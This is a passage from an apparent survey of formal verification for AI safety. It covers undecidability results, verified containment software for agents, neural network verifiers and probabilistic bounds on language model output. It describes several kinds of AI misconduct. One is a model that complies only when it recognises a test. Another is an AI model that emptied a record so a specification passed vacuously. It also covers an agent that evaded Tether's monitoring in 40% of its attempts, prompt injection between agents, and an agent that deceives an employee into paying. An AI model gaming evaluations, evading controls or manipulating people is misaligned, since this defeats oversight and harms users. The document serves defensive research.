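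The proof is valid for the worst case, but it doesn't support Yao's claim that the time needed grows exponentially. Yao also applies the result to systems that may fail on one input in a billion, but the proof requires the permitted failure rate to be below 1/2^*m*. For one in a billion, this holds only up to *m* = 29, where there are about 537 million possible inputs and a computer can try them all.

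Another of Yao's theorems implies that training will almost certainly never find a safe system, because safe systems occupy no volume in the space of possible network weights. The proof shows that a small change to the weights can reduce a system's safety margin, but not that it can make a system unsafe when the margin is larger than required. Yao's experiment also counts against the claim, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems met the safety threshold. If safe systems occupied no volume, almost certainly none would have. A further theorem uses cryptography to hide a trigger for catastrophic behavior, but about half of all inputs activate the trigger, so a few random tests would reveal it.

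*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) studies AI systems that rewrite themselves, using a fixed rule that turns every program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem.

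The paper then concludes that even for a program already proved safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe. The paper's own example contradicts this. In the example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the change makes every program ignore all inputs except zero. The next version of a safe program is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right. The original question was difficult only because one didn't know whether the current version was safe.

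Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. But a fixed outer program could require a proof that each version meets the safety requirement before installing it. Every installed version would then meet the requirement, and the system could keep changing, although it would have to give up improvements it couldn't prove safe.

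A similar reply applies to the paper's argument that a supervisor must be as general as the AI it supervises, and so needs a supervisor of its own. A proof checker can be much less capable than the system that writes the proofs. Rocq's kernel checked Gonthier's proof of the four color theorem but could not have found it.

Großmann cites the results by Agarwal and Yao in an argument against general alignment guarantees, but interprets them more cautiously, as worst-case results that do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

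### What tests of behavior cannot distinguish

People who evaluate AI systems often see only their behavior. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers systems that can change how they act when they notice signs of an evaluation. Suppose one system always follows its rules and another follows them only during tests. If the second system recognizes every test, then

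P(test records | always complies) = P(test records | complies only during tests).

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them. An evaluator who considered the systems equally likely before a million successful tests should still consider them equally likely afterward. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability and proves, under explicit assumptions about what systems can do and what evaluators can observe, that passing a finite evaluation shows only that a system belongs to the class of systems that comply under the evaluation's conditions.

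This limit differs from Rice's theorem because the evaluator lacks information that more computing time won't supply. The limit holds only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. If the second system fails to recognize one test in a thousand and breaks a rule each time, 3,000 independent tests have about a 95% chance of exposing it. Evaluators can therefore make progress by designing tests that are harder to recognize or by examining the network itself.

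### Ways round the theorems

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that can verify every program, but people can still verify particular programs. They designed the C compiler CompCert and the microkernel seL4 with verification in mind, then verified each with a proof that relied on human ideas an automatic search might never have found.

A gatekeeper can also approve only programs that come with a proof, and reject everything else. This method is sound but incomplete, because it rejects some safe programs. If *O* is the set of programs the gatekeeper must approve, *A* the set it does approve and *P* the set of safe programs, it needs only

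*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

Linux uses this approach for small programs that extend its kernel, and its eBPF verifier admits only those it can prove safe. An incomplete check rejects some safe programs, which makes it less useful but no less safe, and how many it rejects depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small abstract machines, using a check that approves a machine only if it contains no forbidden action, even in parts it never reaches. The check approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Rejecting the self-referential programs from the impossibility proofs does no harm, since nobody needs them.

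Another option is to restrict the kind of system being built. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), a Scientific Reports paper by Melo and colleagues, proposes AI architectures that are guaranteed to stop. Gumbau Mezquita describes and disputes the paper. According to Pérez-Acle, Melo and colleagues also fix the length of the input. That second restriction is essential. For example, a program could take an input *n*, run some other program *M* for *n* steps, and delete the records if *M* has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it is safe on every input only if *M* runs forever, so checking its safety is as hard as determining whether *M* ever stops. With inputs of fixed length, one could in principle test them all.

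Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that no algorithm can check safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but an operator who runs one configuration needs a guarantee only for that one.

Testing every input is rarely practical. A prompt of 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions. A limit on running time has a similar drawback, because a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the limit itself. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that answers before the limit will be wrong about this program. Proofs often avoid testing every input by using a system's structure, as the proof for insertion sort does.

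Finally, software can block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, without predicting the program's behavior. A verified framework that checks every action of an AI agent is a restricted design of this kind, because its proof doesn't depend on which actions the model attempts. Blocking can't make a system do something it ought to do, but a deadline makes a failure to act observable. An observer can check "stop within ten steps of the command" after ten steps, but can never observe a violation of "eventually stop".

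### The size of the verifiable domain

A requirement is in the verifiable domain if it has a usable specification, a formal model and a proof that is practical to produce. The theorems show that no automatic method can extend this domain to every safe system, but they don't show how many of the systems people want will be left out. For ordinary software the number may be small, because programmers usually have reasons to believe their programs work, and a proof can spell out those reasons. Nobody chooses the individual weights of a trained network for such reasons, so the hardness results may matter more for trained networks, depending on the size of the network and the requirement.

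All the theorems about checking assume a precise requirement already exists, so they don't explain why honest reporting or non-manipulation is hard to verify. People can't yet state those requirements formally. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* studies the earlier problem of getting people and AI systems to agree on many objectives. With enough objectives or participants, reaching approximate agreement requires a minimum amount of communication, however much computing power is available. This is a reason to specify a few important requirements instead of trying to cover everything people value.

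Engineers can also choose requirements that are easier to confirm. Pérez-Acle recommends wording them so that an observable action by the program is enough to show compliance. For example, engineers can confirm from a log that an agent obtained a signed approval before its first payment, but no finite record is enough to confirm that it will never act without approval.

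## Proving what an agent's software will let it do

An AI agent consists of an AI model and ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. The model only produces text. When it asks to pay a bill or delete a file, the software reads the request and passes it to the bank or the operating system. Programmers wrote this software line by line, so they can verify it with the methods that worked for seL4 and CompCert. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies this software and proves nothing about the model. The paper compares its approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity if active control fails.

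### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

In Moon and Varshney's approach, the software accepts only certain types of action, such as "read this file" or "call this tool", each with its arguments. The proof represents the AI model as a procedure with no code. The verifier, Dafny, can assume only that this procedure returns an action of an accepted type, so it has to consider every such action. The proof therefore holds even if the model is confused, controlled by an attacker or searching for a gap.

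The software responds to each action with an event, which is either an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, or a refusal that has no effect. A policy is a condition on the state before the action, the action, the event and the state afterward. Requirements of this kind are boundary properties because they concern only what crosses the boundary between the agent and the world, not what a text means.

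### A limit on payments

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and its software limits each payment to £100. It is easy to prove that no payment exceeds the limit, since the software checks every amount before sending the payment. But the agent could still lose the company £5,000 by making fifty payments of £100, because the proof doesn't cover the total.

The company wanted a limit on the total, so the software has to remember what the agent has already spent. Let *T* be the running total, which starts at 0, and let the limit be £500. The new rule is:

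approve a payment of *p* only if *p* > 0 and *T* + *p* ≤ 500, and then replace *T* with *T* + *p*.

The claim to prove is the invariant *T* ≤ 500. It holds at the start. If it holds before an action, it also holds afterwards. When the software refuses the action, *T* does not change. When it approves a payment, the new total is *T* + *p*, which the software has already checked is at most 500. The invariant therefore holds after any sequence of actions, and the software refuses the sixth payment of £100.

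The condition *p* > 0 also matters, because without it the agent could request a payment of −£400. The bank might ignore the request while the software reduced *T* by 400. The invariant would still hold, but *T* would no longer measure the money that had left the account.

Timing can cause a similar problem. If *T* is 450 and two requests for £40 arrive together, each passes the check on its own, but together they bring the total to £530. The software has to check and record each payment in a single step that nothing can interrupt. It also needs a rule for payments whose outcome is unknown because the connection failed. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that records an approved action before running it. If the outcome is unknown, the amount still counts against the budget.

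### The soundness theorem

Real payment software also writes logs, formats messages and handles errors. Moon and Varshney therefore use two descriptions, as the seL4 team did. The abstract model contains little more than *T* and the rule, while the concrete model describes what the software does in more detail. Their theorem needs the abstract model to obey its policy for every possible sequence of actions, and it needs three facts about how the two models correspond:

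- They start in corresponding states.
- Whenever the concrete model responds to an action, the abstract model can respond to the same action with a corresponding event, and both end in corresponding states.
- If the abstract response obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete response obeys the concrete policy.

The conclusion is:

for every sequence of actions, every step of the concrete model obeys the policy.

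As with seL4, every concrete run matches an abstract run, and here the two runs have the same actions. Every step of the abstract run obeys the policy, so every step of the concrete run does too.

The argument is short, and most of the work is showing that its premises hold for a particular program. The theorem doesn't weaken as AI models improve, because the proof already covers every action a model could choose.

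The trusted base includes the policy, the definitions of which states and events correspond, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the model's text into typed actions. The theorem applies to the real world only if every effect the agent can have passes through the verified software, an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity.

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps. The proved policy lets the agent read only files in its workspace folder, call only tools on a list, and take at most a fixed number of steps. Dafny then compiled the verified program to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program allowed only the permitted ones.

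Even these rules can leave a specification gap. In the published theorem, a file counts as inside the workspace if its path begins with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /home/ann, the file /home/anna/diary.txt also counts, unless the operator ends the workspace's path with a slash.

### Checking for empty specifications

AI models wrote much of the PocketFlow specification and proof, so Moon and Varshney needed protection against specifications that exclude nothing. The AI model that wrote the safety properties could not see the program, which kept it from simply describing what the program already did. Each specification then had to pass three checks:

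1. Dafny can read it and finds no type errors.
2. Verification fails if someone removes the substance of the proof.
3. Verification fails if an AI model plants a plausible mistake in the proof.

The method needed little compute. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through the program in at most 2.5 seconds. But when the researchers let the AI model see the program for comparison, an empty requirement still got through.

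The program was an agent that retrieves documents from an approved list. The researchers' template had a record of tool calls but none of documents. The AI model identified the mismatch and left the record of tool calls permanently empty. The requirement that every recorded tool call be on the approved list was then true only because there were no recorded calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could read. All three checks still passed, because they test whether the proof as a whole has substance, not whether each requirement does. When the AI model could not see the program, it used the record of tool calls to represent documents, so the requirement applied to them. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each record can contain something.

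### Access rules and rule checkers

The more than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Several tools address these needs, but their developers have proved very different things about them.

Cedar is Amazon's language for access rules, such as "users may read lists they own" or "interns may not create lists". *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs in Lean that Cedar allows a request only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The proofs apply to a 1,673-line Lean model, but applications run a separate 15,693-line Rust program, which the team compares with the model on millions of random inputs. The team found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 through random testing. Cedar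 rules can also be translated precisely into logic, which lets a tool check that a rewritten set of rules grants the same permissions as the old one (*Cedar*, 2024).

Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, so a prohibition with a misspelled field name might prohibit nothing. A separate validator is meant to catch such mistakes, and the team proved that rules it accepts never cause type errors. LeanGuard, the checker by Sankar and colleagues, more cautiously refuses the action if it cannot evaluate a relevant rule.

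Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limitation for agents that take many steps. A Cedar rule could enforce the £500 limit only if other software kept the running total and supplied it with each request. That software would then be part of the trusted base.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler language in which each rule names a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning the user's son. Because the agent might pick another Bob, a rule makes it ask for confirmation if the recipient is not a verified family member. AgentSpec checks such rules before the agent acts, but it includes no proof that the code for identifying family members is correct.

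*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does use a proof. An AI model turns a request such as "never email people outside the company" into a short program and a formal contract, and a verifier proves that the program meets the contract. When the agent runs, however, another AI model reads the agent's text and fills in the program's inputs. If that model reads £1,000 as £10, a verified program meant to block large payments will approve this one. The proof also contributed little to the measured results, because attacks had already stopped succeeding before the researchers added the verification step. An AI judge with no proof also blocked every attack, though it interfered more with ordinary tasks.

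LeanGuard takes its inputs from the agent's structured request and from the application's own database. Its developers proved that it approves an action exactly when the action satisfies the formal meaning of the rules, including rules about earlier events. In simulated customer service, agents carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbid without LeanGuard, and none with it.

### When permitted actions combine into harm

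The fifty payments were harmful only in total, and other permitted actions can combine in less obvious ways. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to upload a status report and to copy a confidential list of servers within its own computer. If the agent copies the list into the report and then uploads the report, it leaks the list using only permitted actions.

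Tether prevents this by giving every file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", which moves with the data. Copying the list into the report makes the report sensitive, so Tether refuses an upload that it would have allowed a minute earlier. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. The team proved seven requirements on its policy in Lean, for action sequences of any length. One is roughly:

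if data is secret at the start, no permitted sequence of actions sends it outside the local network.

This works like the invariant for payments, but uses labels instead of a running total. To be cautious, if a program reads a secret file and then writes another file, Tether treats the second as possibly containing the secret. This causes false alarms, for instance when an agent opens a secret file while searching every file on the computer for a word.

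CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the origin of data to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. One AI model sees only this request and writes a program that finds the notes, gets them summarized, and sends the summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. Instructions hidden in the notes can distort the summary but can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, and can refuse to send private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it. These protections come from CaMeL's design and have no machine-checked proof.

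Peters-Gill and colleagues show that several agents protected in this way can still be unsafe together. One agent may put text from a database into its request to another agent, which treats the whole request, including any instructions hidden in that text, as coming from its user. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never when the agents also sent instructions and data through separate channels. Although the combined failure was rare, an attacker who knows the design can deliberately try to cause it.

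Tracking data does not help when the user asks the agent to obey a document, for example by paying whatever bill is in a file. Whoever wrote the file then chooses the amount and the recipient, with the user's consent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that four independently designed systems leave such cases unsolved, and treats them as a limit of the whole approach. A spending cap would at least limit the loss.

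### The cost in usefulness

Software that refuses every action satisfies Moon and Varshney's theorem, so a guarantee is worth little without a measure of what the agent can still do. The tools' developers used different tests, so one can't rank the tools by these figures.

| Tool | What its developers proved | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Properties of a Lean model of the language | No measurement |
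| AgentSpec | Nothing | Safe robot tasks completed: 58.6% without it, 54.3% with it |
| VeriGuard | Rule programs meet their contracts | Tasks completed under attack: 89.0% without, 85.1% with (Claude Sonnet 4); 43.1% without, 57.1% with (GPT-4.1) |
| LeanGuard | Approvals follow the formal meaning of the rules | Customer service tasks completed: 72.7% without, 70.9% with |
| Tether | Seven requirements on its policy | 4.7% of harmless runs blocked |
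| CaMeL | No machine-checked proof | Tasks completed: 84% without, 77% with |

VeriGuard improved GPT-4.1's results because the attacks had kept that model from finishing its tasks. CaMeL's effect on usefulness varies widely. The LLMbda paper reports that CaMeL blocked every attack in new tests with its policy checks on, but that its usefulness collapsed. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness from their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest.

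How many legitimate tasks an agent can still complete depends much more on the policy than on whether someone has proved anything. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the tasks rarely required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

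Software can also make refusals less disruptive by proposing a permitted alternative. If an agent has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and asks to spend 70, LeanGuard's search can suggest 40 and prove that the rules allow it. The search found a permitted change for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by the details of a request, usually in about two milliseconds. Someone still has to specify which changes respect the user's wishes, because paying part of a bill, for example, may be useless.

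### Which behaviors the boundary can express

A stop command is easier to enforce than it may seem, because the software doesn't need the model's cooperation. It can keep a variable called *stopped*, which only an authorized person can change, and follow this rule:

if *stopped* is true, every action leads to a refusal.

Refusals are not enough if stopping safely requires the agent to finish something, such as the second half of a transfer between two accounts. The rule also doesn't undo earlier actions, so a monthly payment the agent set up at the bank can continue after the agent has stopped completely.

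The table applies the same distinction to all seven behaviors.

| Behavior | What the software can enforce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within permissions | Lists of files, tools and recipients; a limit on total spending | Whether a permitted action is wise |
| Accepting shutdown | No new actions after the command | What the agent set in motion earlier |
| Keeping data confidential | No labeled data goes to unapproved addresses | What readers can infer from permitted messages |
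| Avoiding harm | No actions from a list of dangerous ones | Harm through permitted actions |
| Reporting honestly | Every report comes with a log of actions | Whether the report is true or misleading |
| Making a full effort | Required steps, such as running tests | Whether the agent could have done better |
| Not manipulating users | Approval by a second person | Whether either person decided freely |

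The software can enforce only substitutes for the last three behaviors. Honesty and non-manipulation are properties of content, and Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude them from their method. The quality of work also depends on what the agent could have done, which no log records.

Tests of the other tools suggest how much this leaves out. LeanGuard checks actions but not the text of replies. In customer service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. Sistla and colleagues judged that 28.2% of the runs in one set of coding tests and 22.1% in another could be assessed only by understanding their content. For example, an agent might put harmful code into a file it has permission to edit. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs in its main evaluation, which excluded such cases.

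### Does every effect pass through the verified software?

Effect exclusivity is easiest to defend when the agent has only a few narrow actions, as in PocketFlow. If one of the actions is "run any command", the theorem shows only that the agent ran a command, which could open a network connection that the policy doesn't cover. Many coding agents need this freedom. Tether restores some control by observing what each command does, but the code that interprets these observations is not verified. When the team instructed an AI agent to get around the first version, 40% of its attempts succeeded. After two rounds of repairs, none did. This is encouraging, but testing can't rule out attacks that weren't tried.

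The assumption can also fail because of how the agent's environment is set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the simulation connected to the internet. A proof about the agent's software would not have revealed the connection, because it would have rested on the assumption that there was none. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running verified software inside a sandbox, which restricts the whole program from outside, so that an effect has to get past two separate barriers.

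Neither barrier stops an agent from acting through a person. An agent that has reached its £500 limit can tell an employee that a supplier will cancel an important order unless someone pays £2,000 today. If the employee believes this and pays, the agent's software has sent only a permitted message, and *T* is still at most 500.

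## Proving properties of the trained network

The false story about the supplier comes from the AI model, and software that treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions cannot rule it out. A guarantee against such messages would have to concern the trained network itself. In one respect, a network is easy to prove things about, because it is already a mathematical function and nobody has to build a formal model of it. It combines its input with fixed numbers, called weights or parameters, using multiplication, addition and a few simple nonlinear functions. The running program differs from this function mainly because real hardware rounds numbers. It is much harder to specify the property the network should have and to prove that the network has it.

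### Bounds on a network's output

Most research on verifying networks concerns local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Suppose a network gives every label *j* a score *f*ⱼ(*x*) for an input *x*, such as a photograph, and label *c* scores highest. The network is robust at *x* within a distance ε if

for every *x*′ that differs from *x* by at most ε in each coordinate, and every label *j* other than *c*, *f*_c(*x*′) > *f*ⱼ(*x*′).

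In a photograph, the coordinates are the brightness values of the pixels. There are too many possible changes to these values to test each one, so verifiers compute ranges instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, does this one neuron at a time. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2*a* − *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. If *a* lies in [0.9, 1.1] and *b* in [0.4, 0.6], then 2*a* lies in [1.8, 2.2]. The smallest value of 2*a* − *b* is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are positive, so the neuron's output lies in [1.2, 1.8], and this range becomes an input to the next layer.

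The ranges get looser with depth because interval bound propagation treats values as independent even when they are not. Suppose a second neuron outputs *a*, and the next layer subtracts twice this output from the first neuron's. The exact result is 2*a* − *b* − 2*a* = −*b*, which lies between −0.6 and −0.4. But interval bound propagation subtracts a number in [1.8, 2.2] from one in [1.2, 1.8] and gets [−1.0, 0], a range five times too wide. If the result must stay below −0.1, the network meets the requirement, but this calculation cannot prove it. Over many layers, the excess can grow until the bounds are useless.

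Branch-and-bound tightens the ranges by splitting the problem into cases. The same arithmetic gives [−0.8, −0.2] both when *a* is between 0.9 and 1.0 and when it is between 1.0 and 1.1. This range is below −0.1, which completes the proof. A verifier can also split on a neuron whose input could be positive or negative. The neuron outputs 0 if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive, so both cases are easy to analyze. But 50 such neurons can produce 2^50 cases, about a million billion.

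Better bounds reduce the number of splits. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives the example of two quantities, 1 − *u*/2 − *w*/2 and 1 + *u*/2 + *v*/2, where *u*, *v* and *w* are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Each quantity lies in [0, 2], so interval arithmetic puts their sum in [0, 4]. Adding the formulas themselves cancels *u*, which narrows the range to [1, 3].

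### From aircraft advisories to image classifiers

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced an early solver for such problems in *Reluplex* (2017). They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers that describe an encounter between two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, such as a turn to the left. One requirement was that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Because each input has a physical meaning, engineers could state this requirement for a whole region of inputs rather than for small changes to one example.

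Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier solvers could. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes this mainly to splitting on a neuron only when necessary. Even so, some of the original checks took days, and others never finished.

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

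The networks in the competition varied greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Inputs near known paraphrases get the right label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories are sensible in specified encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image leave its label unchanged |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same |
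| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels leave the label unchanged |

The 94% success rate is weak evidence about large networks, since 1,080 of the problems concerned the sentence classifiers and only 18 concerned VGG-16. Language models are also transformers, but one with a trillion parameters is more than ten million times as large as the transformers in the table.

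One of the sentence classifiers is meant to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which matters for honest reporting. An existing language model converts the sentence into 30 numbers, and the small classifier then labels them. The proof covers every point in a box around the numbers for known paraphrases. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

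Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then becomes less accurate. One network trained this way correctly labeled 83.5% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object. α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the images would still be labeled correctly after changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

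The verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, produced 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner produced one. Verifiers don't have to back up a report of success with a proof that a separate kernel could check, so the whole verifier is part of the trusted base. The organizers hope to require such proofs eventually.

Transformers are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities together. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) say that transformer verification is at a very early stage. If *q* and *k* both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most *q* and at most *k*. The smaller of the two is the tighter bound, but fast verifiers need a single linear formula. Liu and colleagues write the smaller one as *q* − ReLU(*q* − *k*), which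 lets them use existing methods for bounding ReLU. They tested this on small classifiers that label text as positive or negative.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether next-word predictions and attention patterns in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, survive small changes to the numbers that represent each word. Beyond the first layer, their method relies on an error estimate from samples plus a safety margin, so the result is weaker than a proof. The changes were also only a few percent of the distance to the nearest other word, so the region they checked contained no text except the original. In the 355-million-parameter version, they certified 41.1% of cases, though attacks had found no failure in 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

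### Using an understanding of the network

Without an explanation of what a network has learned, a verifier has to check many cases that the explanation could rule out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to use such explanations to shorten proofs. The explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights carry out its computations.

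The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each was right on about 99.9% of lists. The networks all learned nearly the same method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number that gets the most attention. For each network, the researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all lists, with every list equally likely.

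The longest proof runs the network on all 64^4 lists, nearly 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that, in a network of this design, correct answers on certain simpler lists guarantee a correct answer on the original list. The simpler lists contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking them takes about 34 million operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts a list as wrong whenever it cannot confirm the answer.

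Proofs that also used the attention pattern needed about 2 million operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy. Cruder versions of about the same length guaranteed almost nothing. The bound was generally tighter in networks that followed the described pattern more closely, which suggests that it was loose partly because the explanation was imperfect.

The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several weight matrices, and one simple pattern describes their product well. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume the remaining errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. Nobody has found a short explanation for why the errors mostly cancel. In a deeper network, such errors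 could accumulate from layer to layer.

Later work applied the method to other small networks, including some that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a good one should give a short proof and a tight bound. Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, considers the 2024 paper close to a negative result. Even for a toy task, the computation required for the proofs grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the network's size, which would make them impractical for a modern transformer. Dougherty concludes that people should instead use formal methods on the software around AI models. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence so far, although people devised all the proof strategies in the paper, and AI systems might find better ones.

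The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, has argued for relaxing the standard of proof. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each of size 0.01 and either positive or negative. A proof has to allow for a total error of 100, in case they all have the same sign. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total is typically about 1. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed making this kind of reasoning precise. By default, one assumes that two quantities *X* and *Y* are unrelated, so that

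average of *XY* = average of *X* × average of *Y*,

and one revises the estimate if somebody finds a connection between them. Mathematicians often reason this way about prime numbers when they have no proof.

ARC argues that a network may behave well for a reason that has a short explanation but no short proof. Researchers might use such a heuristic explanation to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in tests, or to flag an input on which the model's answer looks normal but arises for a different reason than usual. The 2022 paper left open how to find a general algorithm for this. A heuristic estimate can also be wrong if nobody has noticed a relevant connection, and an attacker who chooses the input may be able to make the errors reinforce each other.

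### Guarantees about a language model's answers

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so one can also ask how likely its answer is to meet a requirement. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute reliable bounds on this probability for a given prompt. The requirement takes the form of a program, called an oracle, that reads a complete answer and accepts or rejects it. The quantity to bound is

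*P* = the sum of the probabilities of all answers that the oracle accepts.

BEAVER starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on *P*. It then builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose it finds accepted answers with a total probability of 0.7 and rejected ones with a total of 0.2. *P* must then be between 0.7 and 0.8, because the answers that make up the remaining 0.1 could be accepted or rejected. The bounds hold no matter when the search stops.

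The researchers tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, writing secure code and not revealing private email addresses. They called a prompt risky if *P* was below 0.9. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER certified 279 of 300 toxicity prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 20 undecided. With the same budget, a method that samples answers certified 34 as risky. Each prompt took about two minutes.

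BEAVER can handle these models, which are far larger than any in the verification competition, because it runs the network without having to reason about its weights. The amount of computation depends mostly on the length and variety of the answers, and the researchers limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens. The guarantee holds only for one prompt, and only when the model chooses tokens at its unmodified probabilities. Adding a word to the prompt requires a new calculation.

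To cover more prompts, the researchers combined ordinary requests with a collection of hostile instructions. They assumed all the combinations were equally likely and ran BEAVER on a random sample. This gave 95% confidence that at least 42% of the combinations in the privacy task were risky for each of the five models. The figure would be different for another collection of instructions.

Moon and Varshney describe two related tools, C3LLM and Lumos. C3LLM estimates how often a model produces harmful output over conversations of several turns, and reports a standard confidence interval. For example, if 6 of 300 randomly drawn conversations contained harmful output, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. This certificate assumes that the conversations are drawn independently from a specified distribution. Lumos provides a language for describing distributions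 of prompts and certifying models on them, and has been applied to models that interpret driving scenes. Its certificates likewise apply only to the prompt distribution its user has specified, so neither tool's certificates cover an attacker who chooses the prompts.

BEAVER can also help check whether a model's visible reasoning predicts what it does. For 22% of the secure code drafts in one model's reasoning and 49% in another's, BEAVER certified that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code. Whether reasoning matches the final answer is a measurable part of honest reporting, because a mismatch would mislead someone who reads only the reasoning. The result does not show whether the model intended to mislead anyone.

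### Scale and missing definitions

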